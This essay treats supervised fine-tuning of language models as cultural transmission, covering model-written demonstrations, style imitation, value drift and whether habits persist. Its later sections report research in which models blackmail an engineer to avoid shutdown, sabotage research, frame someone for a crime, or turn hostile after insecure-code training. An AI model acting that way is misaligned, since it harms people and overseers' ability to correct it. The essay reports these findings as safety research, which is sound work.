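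People may have some protection from careless teachers because they can learn from someone else. *Examining the Possibility of Maladaptive Cultural Evolution through Oblique Transmission* used simulations to test whether children would evolve a tendency to learn from other adults when they could learn from their parents instead. A model in SFT can't choose whom to learn from, so if a contractor writes a bad demonstration and the developer's checks miss it, the model trains on it just as it trains on the good ones.

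## The case for peer transmission

For some language models, other models now write most of the demonstrations, which contractors used to write. Some of these demonstrator models are about as old as the model being trained. Horizontal transmission, or learning from members of one's own generation, may therefore describe current SFT better than parental or teacher transmission does. This classification is also an inference from the theory.

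Contractors could also count as peers. A base model continues text roughly as the people who wrote its pretraining text might have. If we treat the model as one of those people, a contractor writing at about the same time belongs to its generation. But if those people are the model's parents, the contractor is a teacher. We can't use the theory to choose between these views, because it assumes that a learner was born at some date and grew up alongside others. A base model has no such history, and its pretraining text may span centuries. The case for peer transmission is stronger when models provide the demonstrations, because we can at least compare their release dates.

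### How models write demonstrations

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed that a model could write its own demonstrations. They began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an example answer, and used GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, to produce more in four steps:

1. The researchers showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two that it had generated earlier, and had it add new ones.
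2. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction according to whether it was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because it otherwise tended to produce inputs of one kind. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
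4. Software discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones and examples with obvious faults, then added the remaining tasks to the pool for the next round.

This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were correct. Training GPT-3 on these examples still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. A version of InstructGPT that had learned from human demonstrations scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant, repetitive text, so even a wrong answer in the right format could teach it something useful.

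GPT-3 was both source and learner in Self-Instruct, which makes the method more like practising alone than learning from a peer. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used separate models for the two roles. They started from the same 175 tasks but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which could already follow instructions, write 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, then used these to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, the resulting model, Alpaca, beat text-davinci-003 by 90 wins to 89. Alpaca also gave short answers, as text-davinci-003 did.

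*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more recent procedure in detail. To train a version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the developers collected about 2.3 million prompts, many of them repeated with different responses. The prompts included real users' questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises. Other companies' models wrote the reasoning and answers. For example, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to a programming exercise, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. DeepSeek R1 answered the questions about everyday topics and safety.

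The developers then removed unsuitable responses and ran small training experiments to see which groups of demonstrations helped. Finally, they deleted material that overlapped with their evaluation tests. They also built a version that answers without long reasoning. For that version, they replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, and added examples from GPT-5 of how to search the web.

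### How much of the data models write

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes SFT as consisting "mostly of synthetic data", meaning data that models generate. According to an earlier NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote 3.5 million responses to programming problems, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 3.7 million responses to mathematics problems. By comparison, InstructGPT's contractors produced a training set with fewer than 13,000 prompts. Small projects also use model-generated data. For *Mimir* (2026), a model with fewer than 2 billion weights, the developers had Google's Gemma 4 31B generate examples and then check each one in a separate step, though they based many of the examples on human-written text.

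The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a general move from human-written to synthetic instruction data. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish models, is an exception. Only 7.3 percent of its 77,574 SFT instructions were synthetic. People wrote or adapted 49 percent, and the developers converted the rest from existing language datasets.

Counting examples can understate the influence of models, because their responses are often much longer than those people write. NVIDIA removed responses shorter than 5,000 tokens from the reasoning part of its SFT data, while the median response to InstructGPT's contractor-written prompts was 18 tokens. SFT trains on every token of a response, so if people wrote 90 percent of the examples in a mixture of these two kinds, models would still supply more than 95 percent of the training tokens.

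The share is unknown for the industry as a whole and for the leading closed models, whose developers don't publish their training data. Even published reports can be hard to reconcile. NVIDIA's later report names DeepSeek V4 Pro as the main source of reasoning demonstrations for Nemotron 3 Ultra, while the Ultra report credits the mathematics demonstrations to DeepSeek V3.2 and the programming ones to GPT-OSS-120B.

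### What one model copies from another

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made the classic measurements of stylistic imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models on ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online, and compared the style of the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on new prompts. Because ChatGPT's own answers vary, they also compared pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely an imitator could match its style.

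| Measure of style | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

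By the end, an imitator's answers matched ChatGPT's style nearly as closely as ChatGPT's answers matched one another. The imitators also produced less toxic text, because they had learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Factual knowledge did not transfer in the same way. On a test of factual questions, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before imitation and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers then trained it on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers of the same type as the test, and its score rose to 27. So an imitator could come close to ChatGPT on a narrow task if the demonstrations covered it, but training on broad conversation data mostly changed how it wrote.

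Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either far more imitation data or better base models, and developers now have both. After SFT on demonstrations by other models, the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3 solved 57.6 percent of the problems in a 2025 American mathematics competition. Imitation doesn't account for all of that score, because the model's developers had also improved its mathematics before SFT. But the 2023 result no longer supports a general claim that imitation transfers only style.

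Models can also pick up a habit of withholding opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, often became more neutral on contested topics. They attribute this to GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers.

A model can also pick up another model's name if its demonstrations include answers such as "I am ChatGPT". The evidence for this in recent models is indirect. The developers of Olmo 3 removed responses that mentioned other AI developers, and before training the larger model they removed responses in which a model called itself anything other than Olmo. They also added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity and filtered out reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values", presumably because some of the source models were Chinese. These precautions show that the developers found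 or expected such material in the demonstrations, but not how often a model trained on it would have adopted the names or values.

Licences are further indirect evidence that companies expect something valuable to move between laboratories. OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues ruled out commercial use of Alpaca. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), anyone who distributes a model trained on one NVIDIA dataset must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because those models generated the data. A dispute over unlicensed distillation is weaker evidence than the style measurements, because an accusation alone doesn't show which traits, if any, the second model acquired.

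### Classmate, older pupil or teacher

The reasoning demonstrations for Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026, came from Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, all models from rival laboratories released the same year. If models released in the same year count as one generation, this is horizontal transmission.

Models such as ChatGPT also fit the role of teacher less well than contractors do. A contractor writes a demonstration for a model to learn from, but in the conversations that Gudibande and colleagues collected, ChatGPT was answering users. Training a model on those conversations is therefore closer to peer transmission than to teaching.

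The main objection is that the learning runs in only one direction. In the equations for peer learning, everyone in a generation can copy everyone else. But a model that writes demonstrations has to be working before the learner's SFT begins, and it can't learn from the learner unless somebody trains it again. The source is usually more capable as well. Even when the two models come out in the same year, their relationship therefore resembles that of an older pupil to a younger one, where the distinction between oblique and horizontal transmission blurs.

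Engineers call any model that supplies the target a "teacher", even when the term does not fit the theory. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers in a stage after SFT. Ultra wrote the answers, and training moved its probability for each token towards the relevant teacher's. NVIDIA created some of the teachers for the second round by giving Ultra extra training in particular subjects. These teachers were Ultra's children by the engineers' definition, so the case is closer to that of the daughters who persuade their parents to buy greener products.

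The table applies the theory's criteria to this and the other examples. The labels in the last column are inferences.

| Source and learner | Age of the source | Ability of the source | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and itself | Same model | Same | Practising alone |
| Gemma 4 31B and Mimir | Same year | Over 15 times as many weights | Teacher, or much older pupil |
| Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Super | Same year | Larger model | Older pupil |
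| Specialised versions of Ultra and Ultra | Younger | Better in one subject | Child teaching a parent |

However, the most capable model is not always the best teacher. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights improved most when trained on physics solutions from the smallest of three larger models. That model had 30 billion weights, while the other two had about 120 billion. The paper suggests that the largest models' reasoning may have been too complex for the learner to imitate, and that one of them, unlike the learner, rarely reconsidered its steps. If so, a source that resembles the learner has an advantage, which is a point in favor of peers.

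Copying a source can also make the learner worse, even when the source performs better overall. Olmo 3's developers took an early version that averaged 70.3 on a set of tests and continued its SFT with answers by Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2. Olmo's average fell to 64.5. The developers conjecture that Qwen's answers were weaker than the demonstrations Olmo had already learned from.

The horizontal label fits best if we classify whole lines of models instead of individual ones. Researchers who compare African customs call a custom horizontal if a group probably borrowed it from neighbours with different ancestry. If we treat each laboratory's line of models like an ethnic group, a habit that a developer carries over from its previous model is vertical, and one that arrives in a rival's demonstrations is horizontal, however old or capable the rival's model is. LLaMA's acquisition of ChatGPT's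 lists and tone is a clear example, because the researchers supplied the borrowed text themselves and measured LLaMA before and after, whereas researchers in the African studies had to infer borrowing from resemblance.

A line of models can also acquire demonstrations indirectly, through another model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes a way to extract the demonstrations a model was trained on. The researchers gave OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, only the marker that opens a user's turn, let it write a conversation, and compared the result with its 939,000 SFT examples. A second model trained on such output might learn from the people and models that wrote OLMo 2's demonstrations, and its developer might never know who they were.

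Even if the sources are peers, a model in training doesn't have the large circle of friends that makes peer learning fast in the equations. The developer chooses the sources and usually assigns one or two to each subject, as NVIDIA did with GPT-OSS-120B for competitive programming. The developer also discards unwanted behavior. When NVIDIA collected examples of models repairing software, it removed those in which the model kept undoing its own edits. Teenagers learn from their friends without such a filter. Many other models can also learn from the same source, so copying between laboratories may resemble one-to-many transmission more than a group of friends copying one another.

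## Whether habits learned from demonstrations resist later training

Experiments on language models have tested how the order, amount and content of training affect whether a habit lasts. They have rarely varied who wrote the demonstrations, so they are better evidence about whether habits learned early persist than about whether habits learned from a parent-like source do.

### How values change during SFT

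Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' answers to contested questions through SFT and then preference training. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3, and trained each on demonstrations from one of two sets. One had about 256,000 examples from WildChat, and the other had about 47,000 from the set used to train Alpaca. Models wrote the answers in both sets, so the experiment doesn't test demonstrations written by contractors.

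To measure values, the researchers used 550 questions adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times at regular points in training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent. This method measures the stances answers take, which is narrower than what people usually mean by values.

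Stances shifted early in SFT. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. It came close to its peak after about 9 percent of the training, which is still about 70,000 conversations. The researchers saved the model only once every 64,000 conversations, so the change may have come sooner.

Training the same base model on Alpaca's demonstrations raised its support for immigration by 0.15 but its neutrality by only 0.01. Each dataset moved the model towards the stance most common among its examples that resembled the test questions, which was neutral for WildChat (72 percent) and supportive for Alpaca (67 percent). Much of the apparent neutrality learned from WildChat may be a habit of declining to answer, since 62 percent of a sample of its neutral examples were refusals rather than balanced discussions.

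### What preference training changed

The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models preference training on two public datasets, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers, and compared three methods. PPO uses a scoring model and a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT. DPO learns directly from the pairs but still compares the model being trained with the SFT model. SimPO also learns directly from the pairs but without this comparison, and its effect fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

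Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". Their figures for UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, suggest that this conclusion is too strong. The table shows the change in the average probability of a neutral answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
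| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the researchers attribute to SFT on Alpaca. If the table describes the Llama model trained on WildChat, as the accompanying chart does, SimPO reversed nearly half of the increase in neutrality on immigration that SFT had produced. Most of these changes would be better described as "modest" than "minimal".

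Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the datasets limited the changes. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in tone, length or style. This matters because, as the earlier calculation for InstructGPT shows, the shift in odds under PPO depends on the difference between two answers' scores, divided by the weight of the penalty. If supportive and neutral answers score equally well, the odds from SFT stay the same. But with the researchers' penalty weight of 0.05, a score difference of only 0.05 would multiply the odds at the optimum by e^(0.05/0.05), or about 2.7.

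To test their suspicion, they built a dataset in which the answers clearly disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had another model write one answer supporting the topic and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing answer was. For the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, the average rise in the preferred stance over the 11 topics was:

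| Method | Support preferred | Opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 |

DPO could now change the model's stances. On abortion, it raised support by 0.84 when support was the preferred stance in the training pairs, and opposition by 0.90 when opposition was. Bhatia and colleagues say DPO moves a model only part of the way when the preferred stance was rare after SFT. This fits the immigration result, where opposition rose by 0.46, but not the abortion results, where the new stance almost completely replaced the old one.

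The cleanest comparison is between ordinary and contrasting pairs under DPO. With about 61,000 ordinary pairs, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10. With fewer than a sixth as many contrasting pairs, it raised support by 0.53 or opposition by 0.46. The contrasting pairs were also all about contested topics, so the two datasets differed in focus as well as contrast, but the amount of data can't explain the difference in results.

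Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and changing the penalty did change the drift. But the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also differed between methods. The rate for PPO and SimPO was a twentieth of DPO's and a fortieth of SFT's. Some of the persistence may therefore come from smaller steps, which would help any habit survive.

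PPO's results are also less consistent than the main text suggests. In the detailed results for the Llama model trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 when the preference pairs favored opposition, more than DPO did. But the tables give exactly the same changes for the Qwen model trained on Alpaca. Two different models are unlikely to match on every topic, so at least one set of figures is probably a misprint.

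When a penalty protects habits learned in SFT from later training, they persist because the developer chose to apply it. Similarly, in a simulation by Kandler and colleagues, people never revised what they had learned from their parents because the modellers had ruled out such revisions.

### Later training that doesn't disagree

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. Researchers trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with SFT alone and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later training stages. The two groups scored similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and they don't claim that it holds for other companies' models.

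A habit's survival through a later training stage is strong evidence of persistence only if that stage discouraged it. Gemini's later training may have contained little that opposed these habits, just as most of the UltraFeedback pairs contained little disagreement about immigration. A child who moves to a village where people have no opinion on chopsticks will probably go on using them, but this doesn't show that the habit would survive in a village where people disapproved.

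### The pull of pretraining

Other experiments suggest that habits from fine-tuning are fragile. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining set and a small set of demonstrations, and a developer adds a little new data. The theory predicts that the model's fit to each older set worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that set:

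size of pretraining set × loss of fit to it ≈ size of demonstration set × loss of fit to it

If the pretraining set is 100,000 times as large as the demonstration set, later training weakens the effect of the demonstrations 100,000 times as much as that of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining set to a stiff spring and the demonstration set to a soft spring. When the two are joined end to end, the same pull stretches the soft spring much further.

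In this theory, persistence depends only on the amount of data. The derivation treats all the data as one pool, so the order of training plays no role. It also assumes that the data follow a particular distribution, which the researchers call the theory's main limitation.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* tests two predictions of the idea that fine-tuned models are pulled back towards their pretrained behaviour. The first, called resistance, is that moving a model back towards its base version should be easier than moving it forward. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235) and sometimes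 tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if the earlier copies wrote simpler text, training backward would look easier even without any pull towards pretraining.

The other consequence, which the researchers call rebound, bears more directly on persistence. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models given more of the first training performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse than that of models given less. The decline then slowed. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory would predict if pretraining pulls the model back.

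Ordinary SFT explains part of this, because its gradient is largest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If a well-trained model gives an unsafe token a probability of 0.01, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.99, compared with 0.60 if a less trained model gives it 0.40. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity theory, similarly identifies the examples that differ most from a model's predictions as the most likely to trigger a reversion.

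A stronger push can't explain why the better-trained models ended up worse, though. If a single number determined how safe a model was, the better-trained model could lose its lead but never fall behind, because once the two models reached the same level, they would be in the same state and respond to further training in the same way. The longer safety training must therefore have changed something else, and one possibility is a pull towards pretraining.

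The results still don't show that the models were returning to their pretraining behavior, because the unsafe answers also trained them to be unsafe. Later training on an unrelated subject would be a better test. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened models' safety habits, which is harder to explain as the models learning unsafe behavior from the new data.

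Ji and colleagues found that a few hundred examples could undo a habit, whereas Bhatia and colleagues found that habits largely survived training on 61,000 ordinary preference pairs. The content of the later data can explain the difference. Unsafe answers directly oppose a habit of giving safe ones, but most of the preference pairs didn't support either side of the questions that Bhatia and colleagues asked.

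### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Later training can weaken a habit it does not target. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The same kind of training did not produce it when the user in the prompts asked for insecure code for a class.

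This complicates any account in which later training must directly contradict a habit to change it. The demonstrations contained no advice about marriage or world domination, yet they changed how the model answered questions about both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to the changes on the unrelated test questions. Writing insecure code and giving hostile advice seem to have enough in common inside the model that training one also changes the other.

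The damage is broad but uneven. From the model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training, Zhang and colleagues could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, and even the base model's activations were predictive. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well with less damage, but found no strong examples.

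The new conduct isn't necessarily permanent either. A 2025 workshop paper by Tagade, Zhou and Feng, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), reports that strengthening a model's identity can reverse the change.

### Implanting a value or selecting one

If earlier learning helps determine the result, demonstrations may select a value the model already had rather than add a new one. Strictly speaking, SFT always selects, because a base model gives every possible answer some probability. The practical question is how much the result depends on the demonstrations and how much on earlier learning.

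*LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, popularized the case for selection. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use when answering users.

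A thousand examples are too few to teach a model chemistry or history, so the proposal is plausible for knowledge. It is less clearly true for values, which *LIMA* did not track. Human raters can also reward style, as they did when judging models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

Newer experiments test the idea more directly by changing either the training that comes before the demonstrations or the demonstrations themselves. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification, a text that describes how a model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications then went through identical fine-tuning and came out with different values. The demonstrations fitted more than one explanation, and the earlier documents influenced which one the models extended to new situations.

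Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* describes the opposite experiment. Researchers kept the base model and the prompts fixed and changed only who wrote the answers. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's demonstrations. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1, or were the ones that the developers of Olmo 3 had used. The researchers looked for three traits of Gemini models:

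- Blackmail in a contrived scenario
- Doubt that the year was really 2026
- Expressions of distress when users repeatedly told the model it was wrong

Blackmail and doubt about the date appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers but not when the answers came from Olmo 3's data. The rates in the trained models also roughly followed those of the models that wrote the answers. Since only the answers changed, these traits must have come from the demonstrations, which therefore did more than select a format. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the two Gemini models started from different initial weights. Expressions of distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers, so they may come from Gemini's usual prompts or its pretraining.

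The researchers next looked for the answers responsible for each behavior. They found 734 prompts where at least one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce doubt about the date, and swapping the two sets removed it. The same was true for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-playing.

However, deleting these prompts had almost no effect. When the remaining answers came from Gemini, the trait persisted without the examples that seemed to teach it. The researchers consider two explanations. The remaining answers may contain milder versions of the behavior, or they may together suggest a character who would also behave this way. In either case, a developer who wants to remove the trait has to supply answers that show different behavior, because deleting the obvious examples doesn't train the model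 against it.

Selection and implantation therefore describe different parts of the same process. A set of demonstrations can give a model a trait that it would not have learned from other answers to the same prompts. But in situations that set doesn't cover, the model's behavior depends on both the remaining demonstrations and its earlier training.

### Which lessons carry over

In Anthropic's work on Claude, some habits carried over to new situations and others didn't. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce Claude's bad behavior in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They averaged Claude Sonnet 4's results over three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

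| Further training | Size in tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the first set of demonstrations showed the model declining to misbehave in a situation much like the tests, yet training on them barely helped. Demonstrations that also explained why the conduct was right worked much better. Examples of the model advising a user who faced a dilemma were the most efficient, even though the model faced no dilemma itself. In terms Liu and colleagues borrow from human learning, the improvement came from adding instruction to imitation.

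The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, misaligned behavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent, even though the advice still covered the same sort of dilemma.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, before giving them ordinary demonstrations. With a large, well-constructed set of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Because the material resembles pretraining text, the result supports their view that a model falls back on its pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good habits were tied to the Claude character.

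To test whether these habits last, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. The improvements from the documents and from good demonstrations lasted, and the models continued to improve. But the researchers chose tasks that discourage harm, so this stage favored the same behavior as the earlier training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether good habits would survive training that rewarded misconduct.

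A habit can also persist through training but not appear in most situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Someone who saw only the low score on the original test might conclude that the model had acquired a general value, when it had learned only how to behave in one kind of story.

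Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written at the same company seven months later. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results for advice and stories, which were the best of many attempts, but it suggests that those results are exceptions and that developers can't assume a value will spread from a set of demonstrations to the rest of a model's behavior.

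### Order, amount or contrast

The evidence is weak that habits last because they were learned first, which is the explanation closest to the one people usually give for parental influence. If early lessons lasted just because they were early, pretraining would protect a base model's stances from SFT, but those stances changed within the first tenth of that training. Training on contrasting pairs then overrode SFT's own effects. Order does matter in another way, since the documents that Li and colleagues used before the demonstrations changed what the model learned from them. Early lessons may therefore affect how a model interprets later ones more than whether it resists them.

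The amount of data matters when its content is similar, as when 85 million tokens of ethical reasoning worked better than 30 million. But several results show that a larger body of training does not reliably outweigh a smaller one. In Google DeepMind's experiment, blackmail increased when Gemini's answers were used for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all of which had led to a refusal. Three million tokens of advice did as much as 85 million tokens of demonstrations. Training on 9,453 contrasting pairs changed stances that SFT had established with a quarter of a million examples.

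Contrast in the data explains most of the results on persistence. A habit tends to survive later training that does not favor an alternative, and it tends to change when later answers clearly differ from what the model would have written. This fits the findings that stances stayed stable under ordinary preference training but collapsed under contrasting pairs, and that unsafe answers quickly undid safe habits. It also fits Google DeepMind's experiment, where deletion failed and only substituting different answers removed the trait.

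Contrast doesn't fully explain whether a habit resists later training. SimPO moved the Llama model towards support but hardly at all towards opposition, although the contrast was the same for both. A small learning rate or a strong penalty can also protect a habit from data that opposes it. Emergent misalignment shows that contrast in one subject can change behavior in another, so a developer can't always tell from the later data which habits it opposes.

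People's habits may depend on contrast too. If the remedies that people in the Brazilian communities learned as adults were for other illnesses, they gave nobody a reason to give up the remedies learned from their parents.

### How to isolate the source

None of these experiments compares demonstrations by contractors, a related model and an unrelated model, then tests how well each set of habits survives later training. Google DeepMind's experiment comes closest, because it varied who wrote the demonstrations while keeping the prompts fixed. But all the writers were models, and the experiment ended with SFT, so it didn't test whether the habits survived further training.

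A child knows who is speaking and may trust a parent more than a stranger, but the SFT formula contains only the prompt and the response, so two writers who produced identical text would have the same effect on the model. In such an experiment, the source can influence persistence only through differences in the text, such as its wording, its variety or the hidden signals that pass between related models.

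An experimenter could start with an issue on which the base model favors each side equally often. The experimenter would give the same 10,000 prompts and guidelines to contractors, to an earlier model with the same starting weights, and to an unrelated model. The three sets of answers would have similar lengths and the same share favoring one side. The experimenter would then train a separate copy of the base model on each set until it favored that side 80 percent of the time on new prompts. Training every copy to the same level matters because one set might be easier to learn, and the experimenter could otherwise mistake a stronger habit for a more persistent one.

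Fresh copies of each trained model would then go through one of two kinds of further training, at the same learning rate. One would teach mathematics without covering the question. The other would use increasing numbers of contrasting pairs that favor the opposite side. Persistence would be measured as the number of opposing pairs needed to bring the model back to 50 percent. If this took 2,000 pairs for habits learned from the related model and 500 for habits learned from the other two, the parental prediction would have some support.

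To test whether wording was responsible, the related model could also paraphrase the contractors' answers without changing their content. If habits learned from the paraphrases lasted as long as those learned from the related model's own answers, the cause would be how that model words its answers rather than their content.

The effect of training order needs a separate test. The experimenter could have the contractors argue for one side and the related model for the other, then train one copy of the base model on the contractors' answers first and another on the related model's answers first. The experimenter would then repeat both runs with the sides swapped, in case one side is easier to learn. If the copies always favored the side they learned second, recency would matter most. If they always favored the side they learned first, early learning would explain what people often credit to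 parents. Descent itself would seem to make a habit last only if the copies favored the related model's side whether they learned it first or second.

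## Whether traits spread and turn over quickly between models

The equations for turnover assume a population of many individuals who learn separately, and language models may not form one. A laboratory trains one model and runs copies of it for all its users, so every copy has the same habits. The laboratory may pretrain the next model from scratch and keep only the habits it wants. Engineers can replace all the copies at once, so a new habit doesn't have to spread from one copy to another.

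The theory would add little for a laboratory with a single model. In the formula of Aoki and colleagues, a new trait that is copied at random has a fixation probability of 1/N, where N is the number of models. With one model that probability is 1, so every change takes over, and the formula only restates that models change as often as developers change them.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, object to treating models as learners in a culture. They class large models with writing, print and markets, as technologies that let people use information other people have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. People perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals, while the technology transmits and reorganises what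 they produce. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on this work, calls it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If this view is right, it is a mistake to ask how fast habits spread between models as if the models learned from one another.

But the comparison with print is a weaker objection than it seems. Scholars can trace a misprint through successive editions of a book without assuming that books have minds. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) explains that evolution requires only variation, transmission and selection. It describes AI systems both as products of culture, which people compare, modify and eventually abandon, and as sources of new cultural traits. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) suggests analysing training on human feedback as cultural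 selection that acts on AI.

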